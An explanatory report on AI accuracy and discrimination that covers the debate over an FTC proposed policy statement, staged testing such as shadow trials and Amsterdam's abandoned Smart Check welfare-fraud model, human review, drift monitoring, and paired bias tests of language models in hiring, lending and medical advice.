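Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, supports this part of the proposal. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he agrees that consumers deserve to know when a system pursues materially different goals from those they expect. He also endorses the demand for prominent disclosure and the separate treatment of hallucinations. But he thinks the FTC has not shown that companies made the promise it attributes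 to them.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, called the proposal "an important step" but wanted it to go further. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) recommends that companies disclose when an answer relies on media controlled by hostile governments. This recommendation has little to do with credit or hiring, but it shows that the theory could cover any hidden influence on an output, regardless of its political leaning.

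The R Street Institute shares the FTC's worry about state laws but not its solution. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), it counts more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states, and argues that developers can't build a separate version of a model for each one. The institute wants Congress to set national rules and opposes federal policing of what AI systems produce.

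### The case against it

Critics first dispute the claim that consumers expect accuracy regardless of other goals. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) replies that consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state laws against discrimination. It cites a poll by a civil rights coalition in which 66% of people supported testing AI systems for racial and gender bias before companies use them in hiring, housing or lending, and 75% wanted companies to prove that such systems don't discriminate. The poll is good evidence of what people want but weaker evidence of what they expect, since someone who thought companies already did this would have less reason to demand it.

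The FTC's evidence has the same weakness. Sayyed notes that the 90% figure may show that people rely on AI answers, but not what they believe about a developer's training goals. He regards slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, vague praise that the law doesn't treat as a factual promise. A tenant-screening developer that advertises a specific accuracy figure makes a much clearer promise, so the theory fits its product better than it fits a chatbot.

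The ACLU argues that the FTC confuses speech with conduct. A chatbot's answer may be protected expression, but rejecting a job applicant is an act, and the law has long regulated discriminatory acts. The ACLU also uses one of the FTC's exemptions to argue against the proposal. If consumers don't expect AI systems to produce content the First Amendment leaves unprotected, they have no reason to expect illegal discrimination either. That argument works for decisions that are plainly unlawful, but it doesn't settle cases where a disparity's legality is disputed, which now include most disparate impact in lending.

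EPIC goes further and argues that algorithmic discrimination is itself unfair under Section 5, because no benefit outweighs the harm to the people it shuts out. That claim is too broad, since a tool with unequal error rates may still help landlords and many tenants. The argument is strongest when a search has found an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, because the extra harm from keeping the original model then brings no benefit. The FTC abandoned such cases a week after EPIC filed its comments.

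Another objection is that the FTC applies its principle selectively. A chatbot that refuses a request for undisclosed safety reasons steers the user away from her goal just as much as one whose answer reflects an undisclosed equity goal, but the FTC exempts some of these refusals and condemns the equity-driven answers. Sayyed thinks the FTC should either require disclosure of both or produce evidence that consumers expect only one. The ACLU warns that the government could use such a rule to punish views it dislikes.

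The claim that Section 5 overrides state law is the weakest part of the proposal. The FTC itself says that a prominent disclosure prevents deception. Sayyed explains that a developer can therefore change its system to comply with Colorado's law, tell its customers, and satisfy both governments. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests the FTC might respond that state laws pressure developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully, and so obstruct the purpose of federal law. No court has ruled on that theory, and judges would not have to defer to the FTC when deciding it.

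Several groups asked the FTC to drop the proposal. They include the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, and nine civil rights organisations led by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026).

### Does the proposal reach testing?

The FTC's theory concerns what a system does and what its developer tells people about it. Measuring error rates by group doesn't change any output or mislead anyone, so testing alone would not be deceptive. The proposal also gives companies a reason to test, since they can't say how often a system is wrong without measuring it.

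The proposal could still discourage testing indirectly. A company that measures a gap, changes its model and records the reason has documented that it pursued a goal other than accuracy, so a cautious lawyer might advise it not to measure the gap at all. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says the proposal creates confusion about how companies can legally assess bias. If that confusion keeps a company from looking for a gap, the company can't fix it and remains exposed to claims from applicants who discover it.

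The risk also depends on what the developer changes. The theory barely applies if a developer chooses the model with the smaller gap from two equally accurate ones, because it hasn't made the output worse to serve another goal. The theory fits well if the developer lowers one group's scores below the best estimate of its members' risk and still advertises "our most accurate predictions".

Disclosure is an easy precaution in either case. A developer could tell landlords that several models predicted missed rent about equally well, and that it chose this one because it wrongly rejected fewer good applicants in the worst-served group. Arnold & Porter says it is unclear whether a general statement that outputs comply with discrimination law would be enough, so a specific one is safer. It also warns that customers who adapt a developer's model may face the same risk. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy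 Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) advises companies to check whether their records identify competing goals and whether their public claims match what the model is designed to do. However, an applicant in another group might cite the disclosure as evidence that race influenced the choice of model. That risk is smaller if the developer can also identify the fault it corrected.

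### Does correcting an error for one group reduce accuracy?

Reducing a disparity can make a system more or less accurate, depending on the change. The proposal's title implies that companies suppress accuracy when they reduce a disparity, while Odette Williamson of the NCLC says that testing and removing bias "make systems more accurate, not less".

Fixing bad data usually improves accuracy, as the rent-payment records did in the tenant example. ZwillGen gives the example of early face recognition, which worked best on white men because they dominated the training photographs. Adding other faces improved the software for the people it had served badly. The NIST results described earlier show large differences between groups in a 2023 algorithm, so the firm goes too far when it says that these systems now work equally well for everyone. But those differences support its main argument, since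 software that often confuses members of one group with each other has an accuracy problem as well as a fairness problem.

Changing a decision rule when the scores are already correct can reduce accuracy. The lenient rule for group B left the share of correct decisions at 88% only because the people it approved had an even chance of paying. Had the landlord also approved people with a 70% risk of falling behind, seven in ten of those extra approvals would have been mistakes. The landlord might accept those mistakes in order to approve the three in ten who would pay, but should not describe the change as an improvement in accuracy.

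In other cases the answer depends on what the system is supposed to predict. The version of the hospital algorithm that predicted illness instead of cost was better at finding sick patients, though worse at finding patients with high costs. The ACLU cites a similar case at LinkedIn, whose algorithm recommended men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively. The algorithm may have predicted well who would apply, but its recommendations were a poor guide to who was qualified.

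The FTC would therefore have to establish a system's purpose before it could show that a developer had suppressed its accuracy. For a decision system, the natural standard is the purpose the company wrote down before testing. A developer that promised to find the sickest patients could defend the switch from predicting cost to predicting illness as a correction. If it had promised to forecast spending, it would need to tell its customers about the change.

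## What does a trial under live conditions catch that earlier tests miss?

A live trial can show that current applicants differ from the people in the test data, that information arrives late or incomplete, or that staff don't use the output as planned. Any of these problems can make a system fail even after it passes a careful test on past cases. For example, in 2023 Amsterdam's welfare department piloted a model that it had corrected for bias. The model had wrongly flagged one group of people too often in the first tests, and it did the same to a different group in the pilot.

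### From stored data to full use

A developer can put three stages between a test on stored data and full use. In a shadow trial, the system runs on live cases, but staff work as before, without seeing its outputs. Hospitals often call this a silent trial, and *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) treats the two terms as synonyms. In a pilot, staff act on the outputs for a small number of people, with safeguards. In a staged release, the deployer extends the system step by step and stops if the results cross limits it set in advance.

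| Stage | What it measures | Who bears the risk | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow trial | Accuracy on current cases, missing data, late results | Nobody is treated differently | What staff and the public will do with the output |
| Pilot | Staff behaviour, workload, harm to the people flagged | The people in the pilot | Rare errors and small gaps between groups |
| Staged release | Rare errors, differences between sites, adaptation by the public | A growing share of the public | What would have happened without the system, unless some people or sites stay on the old process |

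Many failures in a shadow trial don't involve wrong predictions. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software for running such trials in hospital laboratories and list eligible cases the system never finds, images it can't open, computations that crash and results that arrive too late to use. If a tool is right in 90% of the cases it scores but a fifth of its results come after the decision, staff get a correct answer in time in 72% of those cases.

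Shadow trials also prevent leaked answers, because the outcomes haven't happened yet. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model meant to direct rental assistance to people at risk of homelessness. In September 2022 the researchers used it to list 100 people, then left the existing process to decide who got help. Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, close to the 20% that earlier tests had predicted. The true risk may have been higher, because 12 people on the list received rental assistance anyway, which may have kept some of them housed.

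The model would have sent help to 17 people whom the existing process missed. So when a system offers help, a shadow trial can leave some people without it while researchers wait for proof. The researchers nevertheless planned a randomised trial as the next step, because a correct forecast of homelessness doesn't prove that rental assistance prevents it.

Many shadow trials measure less than they could. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against ground truth established on the spot, and relatively few discussed how people would interact with the tool.

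A pilot has to limit the damage from errors that nobody foresaw. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends explicit human approval, restricted permissions for the software and a fallback process that staff have already tested. But a pilot of a few hundred people proves little about rare errors, even if no errors occur.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends fixing the stopping criteria for a staged release in advance. Suppose an agency will tolerate false accusations against up to 1% of honest claimants, and the first stage covers 1,000 of them. At that limit, it would expect about 10 false accusations, and it might decide to stop at 18. A system with a true rate of 1% would reach 18 by chance less than 2% of the time, while one with a true rate of 3% would do so about 99% of the time. A single case of irreversible harm, such as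 an eviction, may be reason enough to stop. The agency should also specify in the rule who can stop the system and what happens to the people it has already flagged.

### Why the results change

*The people are different.* Stored cases come from earlier years and often from a selected group, such as people whom somebody already suspected.

*Live data differ from the data used in earlier tests.* In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested software that reads doctors' notes to detect six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On 263 stored notes, the software detected current side effects with an F1 score of 0.92 out of a possible 1. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found. When they ran the software silently for three months in 2025 on 884 new notes from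 the same health system, the score fell to 0.72.

The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the live one also covers whether the software correctly reported the doctor's view of the cause and how certain the doctor was. But the software had scored at least 0.92 on those tasks too when tested on stored notes, so the different calculation is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to new record templates, a wider range of patients and different note-writing habits. Running the software on all 884 notes cost about $18.50, so computing costs were no reason to skip this stage.

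A model can perform almost as well in a live trial as it did in earlier tests. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe a model they built to detect a treatable mutation in images of lung cancer tissue. Its AUC was 0.896 on stored samples from the original tumour and 0.890 in a silent trial. They had already found that it was much worse on samples from cancer that had spread, with an AUC of 0.760, and left those out of the live trial. They calculated that the model could replace up to 43% of rapid genetic tests without making the screening less accurate. No patient skipped a test, so it remains unknown whether doctors would trust the model enough to leave one out.

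Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, introduced a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red alert. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), observers in the clinics noticed that the clinics' systems were often too slow to deliver the advice in time, a problem that earlier testing had missed. Penda then ran the tool for clinicians in the comparison group without showing them the alerts. This recorded which alerts they would have received and made the two groups easier to compare.

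A live trial can reveal how people adapt to the system. Once applicants learn that a certain answer leads to an investigation, some will change it even though their circumstances are the same. A shadow trial can't detect this because its outputs have no consequences for applicants.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening so that the city could investigate fewer people and find a larger share of faulty applications. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

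The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the magazine MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined the project in 2025. European privacy law barred the city from giving them applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports explains the analysis in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and acknowledges that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

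Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. It sent applications with a risk score above 0.56 for investigation. The city had trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republication of MIT Technology Review's story. These cases were a poor sample of ordinary applicants, because more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label depended on subjective judgment.

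For its first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. By that measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

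The city's measure understated one of these gaps for innocent applicants. Lighthouse Reports' figures show that the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones, so the non-Dutch rate was about 30% higher. Among applicants who needed no investigation, it flagged 43.9% of the non-Dutch and 25.9% of the Dutch, so the non-Dutch rate was about 70% higher. The results differ because the city's measure divides by everyone in the group, and a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants in the data needed no investigation. But flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often (39.6%, against 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants), so someone who looked only at how often flags were wrong would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

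To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. It gave less weight to faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones, and did the reverse for applications that needed no investigation. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked for, had grown.

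Later simulations make that side effect less surprising. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that this technique does the most harm to small groups in which the trait is more common. Overall accuracy and measures of equal treatment don't reveal this harm, so the paper recommends comparing each group's error rates before and after the change.

The city then moved to a pilot in which flags had real consequences. Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model between spring and late summer 2023.

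| Process | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, first test | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | About equal | Men, about as before |
| Corrected model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports found that the model also led to more investigations rather than fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at identifying faulty applications. Lighthouse suggests that the threshold was too low, which is plausible for a model trained on data in which half the cases were problems. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed, or investigators may have judged flagged cases differently, and the totals aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

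The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take about 3,200 people of each sex, four times as many as the pilot had. If both error rates were higher and the relative gap were still 22%, fewer people would be needed.

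The city's account of the pilot is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model "appeared to perform better" than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. These reported improvements are difficult to reconcile with more investigations and an almost unchanged success rate. Lighthouse Reports published its totals and code, so its version is easier to check.

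The sources also disagree about what caseworkers did during the pilot. MIT Technology Review describes a human reviewing the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, which made a direct comparison impossible. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register says an employee checked each application the model flagged. So staff probably reviewed the flagged applications without anyone repeating the old screening on all of them. Assigning applications at random to the model or to caseworkers would have given the city a proper comparison.

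In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Did testing work, or should the project never have begun?

On one reading, this is how testing should end when a system fails. The city measured bias in its model and in its caseworkers, tried the model on a limited number of people, and abandoned it within months. By contrast, Michigan's unemployment agency let its software issue fraud accusations for almost two years. Paul de Koning, who managed the Amsterdam pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought the total close to the 6,400 applications in the calculation above, but only if the team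 had left the model unchanged.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that stopping was "a bit like no decision", since the city went back to caseworkers whose results were also biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than staff. They have a point, and Amsterdam has several times postponed the report it promised on human bias in the welfare process.

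Opponents held that better results would not have justified the project. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, asked the city to stop in March 2022, two months before the team ran its first bias test. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other inputs but continued the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting for one characteristic could leave migrant women, for example, worse off without anyone noticing. He thought the city should instead look for people who were entitled to welfare and hadn't applied.

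A trial can show whether a model finds faulty applications and whom it wrongly flags, but not whether a city is entitled to score everyone who asks for help, and the council's objection needed an answer before the city spent four years on development. The pilot worked as a test, but it came too early. Lighthouse Reports describes no trial of the corrected model on new applications before the pilot. A shadow trial in spring 2023 might well have exposed the excess flags before they led to any investigations.

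### Can a human reviewer make up for a weak model?

Amsterdam responded to concerns about errors with human review. The Algorithm Register lists three employees who would handle a flagged application before anyone refused benefits. One would check whether it needed investigating, another would investigate, and a third would decide. The city also planned training against automation bias, the tendency to defer to software even when one's own judgment would have been correct. These checks could prevent a wrongful refusal, but they were less able to prevent the delay and intrusion of an investigation, which was the harm the city had set out to reduce.

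Whether reviewers improve a system depends on when they defer to it. Suppose reviewers working alone are right 80% of the time, the software is right 60% of the time, and reviewers simply accept its answer in half of all cases:

accuracy = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 80% = 70%

With the software, the reviewers are more accurate than the software alone but less accurate than they would be without it. If they defer to it equally often whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy will always lie between the software's and their own unaided accuracy. To do better than both, they have to recognise its mistakes. Even reviewers who accepted 80% of its correct answers but only 20% of its wrong ones would improve only slightly, to about 83% accuracy, assuming that their own mistakes were unrelated to the software's.

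Gallifant and colleagues measured what reviewers do in practice by giving 17 research staff 20 patients' notes, some with the software's suggestions and some without. With suggestions, the median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242. Staff also agreed with each other more about how severe the current side effects were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other.

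Accuracy improved much less. Staff gave the correct severity in 76% of cases without help and 81% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. About a fifth of the assisted answers were still wrong, so with agreement that high, staff must often have made the same mistakes. Gallifant and colleagues think reviewers anchored on the suggestions, and warn that this could make them complacent, but they did not design the study to distinguish useful consistency from uncritical copying. The help more clearly improved another task, reporting whether the doctor blamed the treatment, which staff did correctly in 93% of cases with help and 86% without.

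These results support human review when the system is already fairly good and its evidence is easy to check, as it was here because the software highlighted the sentences behind each suggestion. They don't support relying on reviewers to correct a weak system's errors. Rite Aid's staff could see both photographs and still acted on false matches, and the doctors in the hospital study removed little of the algorithm's bias. Agreement between the reviewer and the software is also poor evidence that either is right. If staff approve 98% of flags, the software may be excellent or the staff may have stopped checking. To tell which, testers would have to plant known errors among the flags.

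If one model wrongly flags 200 people and another 50, reviewers of the first model have four times as many false alarms to check and will probably dismiss a smaller share of them. Reviewers also rarely see the people the system failed to flag.

### When to test again

A shadow trial or pilot also provides the baseline for monitoring. The deployer should record the error rates for each group and figures that are available immediately, such as the share of people flagged, the share of records with missing fields and how often reviewers overrule the system. Error rates may take months to establish, but a change in the share flagged is visible within weeks.

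How much drift should trigger a new test depends on the number of cases and the harm an error does. Suppose a system flagged 12% of people in its trial and now handles 2,000 a month. If nothing has changed, the monthly rate should almost always stay within three standard errors of the baseline:

12% ± 3 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 2,000) = 9.8% to 14.2%

A month outside that range calls for an investigation, and for a new test if there is no harmless explanation. Chance alone would put a month outside the range about once in 30 years. With a limit of two standard errors, this would happen about once every two years, but the extra investigations may be worth the trouble if mistakes are serious. The calculation treats the 12% as exact. If the trial also covered only 2,000 people, the range widens to about 3 points either side.

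Smaller groups need longer periods. For a group with 200 cases a month, the range is almost 7 points on either side, so its flag rate could rise by half without setting off an alarm. Over six months, the range narrows to less than 3 points.

Errors can rise while the flag rate stays steady, because the system may be flagging the same number of people but more of the wrong ones. The deployer also needs to establish the ground truth for a random sample, including people the system didn't flag, and compare the results with the release criteria. Suppose the limit for false positives is 2%, the rate in the trial was 1.2%, and a later sample of 1,500 people who should not be flagged contains 27 false positives. The measured rate is now 1.8%, with a confidence interval from 1.1% to 2.5%. Because the upper end is above the limit, the system no longer meets the standard required at launch, and the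 deployer should test it again.

Some changes to a system justify a new test even before its performance figures change. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* lists changes to the model, its instructions, its sources of information, the screen staff use and the software's permissions as reasons to consider validating a system again. The deployer can first run the new version as a shadow trial beside the old one and compare the two on the same people before switching.

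## How are decision systems and chatbots built on language models tested?

Testers of a system built on a language model run each case several times, compare pairs of cases that differ only in a name or another sign of a person's group, hold whole conversations with the system, and try to provoke harmful answers. In hiring, paired tests of recent models have mostly found small racial gaps or none, but the results depend on the model and on which output the company uses. For chatbots that advise the public, a model's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how well people do with its help.

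### What changes with a language model

A language model is software that learns from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions and follow written instructions. A company can turn one into a CV screener, a claims assessor or a customer-service chatbot by writing a prompt, the instructions sent to the model with each case. The company usually rents the model from a supplier.

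The general procedure for building a realistic test still applies, but language models complicate it. Most choose their words partly at random, so the same CV may pass once and fail the next time. Small differences in wording can also change the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

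Testers can't list all of a chatbot's possible inputs in advance because customers can type anything, whereas a conventional credit model accepts a fixed set of fields. The supplier may also change the language model after the company has tested it.

### Repeated runs

Testers first need to know how often the system gives different answers to the same input. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a model ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases, changing nothing between runs, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per case. On average, two runs of the same case produced different decisions 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

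Suppose a tester changes a patient's race and the decision changes in 8% of cases. That may be nothing but the model's ordinary inconsistency. Bellibatlu and colleagues show how the two are related for a yes-or-no decision:

expected share of changed decisions = average disagreement between identical runs + (difference in probability)²

For example, a claims assessor might approve a claim in 90% of runs when the claimant has a White-sounding name and 80% when she has a Black-sounding one. Two runs with the same name disagree 18% of the time for the first name (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 32% for the second, an average of 25%. When the tester swaps the names, the decision changes 26% of the time. The ten-point gap in approvals raises the rate of changed decisions by only one point, so a tester who counts changes without checking their direction will probably miss it.

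The average approval rate can also hide inconsistency. A system that approves 60% of claims may approve the same 60% every time, or it may give every claimant a 60% chance. Testers can tell the difference only by running each case repeatedly, so a test report should include the spread of results for each case.

Developers can reduce the randomness in a model's decisions. One way is to lower its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran four models on their own machines, and setting the temperature to zero removed all disagreement between repeated runs in three of them. The decisions of a model hosted by a supplier still varied between runs. Taking the majority decision of five runs removed 39% of the main model's disagreement. Testers should use these methods only if the live system will use them too, because otherwise they are testing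 a more consistent system than the one claimants will face.

Testers can also mistake random variation for bias when they compare several groups. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) admit that an earlier draft compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two identical runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial bias. But if scores follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of six random scores are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two random scores. Testers should compare a six-group spread with the spread of six identical runs.

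### A paired test in numbers

In a paired test, testers submit two copies of the same case that differ only in a detail suggesting which group the person belongs to. For example, a company could make two copies of each of 1,000 CVs, put a White-sounding name on one and a Black-sounding name on the other, and submit them separately.

| Result | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Both copies advance | 530 |
| Neither copy advances | 410 |
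| Only the White-named copy advances | 36 |
| Only the Black-named copy advances | 24 |

White-named copies advance 56.6% of the time and Black-named copies 55.4%, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. Only the 60 pairs with different results provide evidence about the gap. McNemar's test checks whether they are too lopsided to be chance:

(|36 − 24| − 1)² ÷ (36 + 24) = 121 ÷ 60 = 2.0

A result must be above 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level, so this gap could be chance. If a steadier screener split only 24 pairs, 18 in favour of the White name and 6 in favour of the Black one, the gap would still be 1.2 points, but the result would be 121 ÷ 24, or 5.0, which is significant. To detect a true gap of this size with 80% power, the company would need about 3,300 pairs for the erratic screener and 1,300 for the steadier one.

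Pairing makes the test much more precise. The margin of error around the 1.2-point gap is about 1.5 points either way, compared with 4.4 points if the company had used 1,000 different CVs for each group.

Testers should use many names per group, because a single name may also suggest a person's age, class or country of birth. They should also try other signals, because conclusions about bias can depend on the signal used, as the title of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) indicates. A screener unaffected by names might still respond to a pronoun, a dialect or membership of a society for Black engineers.

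A paired test needs no ground truth, so a company can run it before it has hired anyone. But it can't show whether the screener picks good employees. It also misses rules that treat identical CVs alike but disadvantage one group, such as a penalty for career breaks, which affects more women than men, so a company also needs to compare selection and error rates between groups of real applicants.

### Conflicting results in hiring

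In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real US job advertisements and asked whether each candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Seven favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and these results remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the later models also favoured women, one by 5.8 points.

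Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They paired each of 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency patient cases with 40 different names, and had the models rate, accept or reject, and rank the cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, plausible racial gaps were at most half a percentage point in either direction.

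Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in the patient rankings to check that their method could find bias. The method reliably detected large gaps but not the smallest ones, so the study can't rule out small gaps in rankings of patients or loan applicants. Appearing first on the list raised candidates by about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four, at least as much as any demographic effect measured in the rankings. A company that has a model rank candidates should therefore shuffle the list several times and average the resulting rankings.

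Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported, wrongly, that rewording the instructions reversed the racial gap. The names in that part of the test had ended up on different applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the apparent effect shrank from 0.32 points on a five-point scale to 0.01.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimate each candidate's salary. Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions.

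However, the versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names. The woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and "people manager" and the man as "technical" and a "technical lead", and an employer could reasonably pay those people differently. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 300 CVs with identical descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

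Realistic detail in the prompt can also affect test results. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different models, signals and outputs. GPT-3.5 favoured men in both interviews and salaries. A reassuring interview result for a newer model is not evidence about the salaries it would suggest. Vohra and Ravikiran's study is the best guide to recent models used for simple accept-or-reject decisions, and it suggests that any gap based on names alone is small. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which none of these studies tested.

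### Lending and medical decisions

The evidence for mortgages is less reassuring, though it comes from small models that anyone can download. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four of them on real US applications, comparing versions of the applications from mainly white and minority neighbourhoods under four different prompts, in 267,936 evaluations. When a model rejected both versions, it gave more reasons, and different ones, for the minority version. This happened even in a model with almost no gap in its decisions. The models' reasons also poorly matched those of real lenders.

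Instructions to avoid bias didn't reliably help and sometimes widened the gaps. Across models, the instructions increased the disparity in use of the vague reason "Other", which gives a rejected applicant little to contest. A lender that tested only approval rates would miss these disparities, so it should compare the explanations in each pair as well as the decisions.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations (combinations of a model and its settings). They varied each patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them with a name. In the larger of their two experiments, none of the 1,386 comparisons between patients was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were no longer new. The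 evidence against bias was stronger for pain ratings than for prescriptions, because the smaller experiment could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

The same White male reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. A hospital that only compares groups could therefore choose a system that gives every group the same wrong dose, so it also needs to check the answers against ground truth.

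### Conversations with real and simulated people

A chatbot's accuracy also depends on what its users say and whether they understand the reply. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care each problem needed. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches.

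| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People without a chatbot were better at naming conditions than people with one, and about as good at choosing care. The transcripts help explain why. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but people often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions.

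Scores on medical exam questions didn't predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may ask users better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher exam scores will lead to better results for users, and a developer can find out only by testing with people.

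Simulated users, which are language models instructed to play customers or patients, are much cheaper than real ones. A company can run thousands of long conversations overnight and repeat them after every change. But Bean's simulated patients did better than real people, and their success at naming the condition in each case did not predict which cases real people found difficult.

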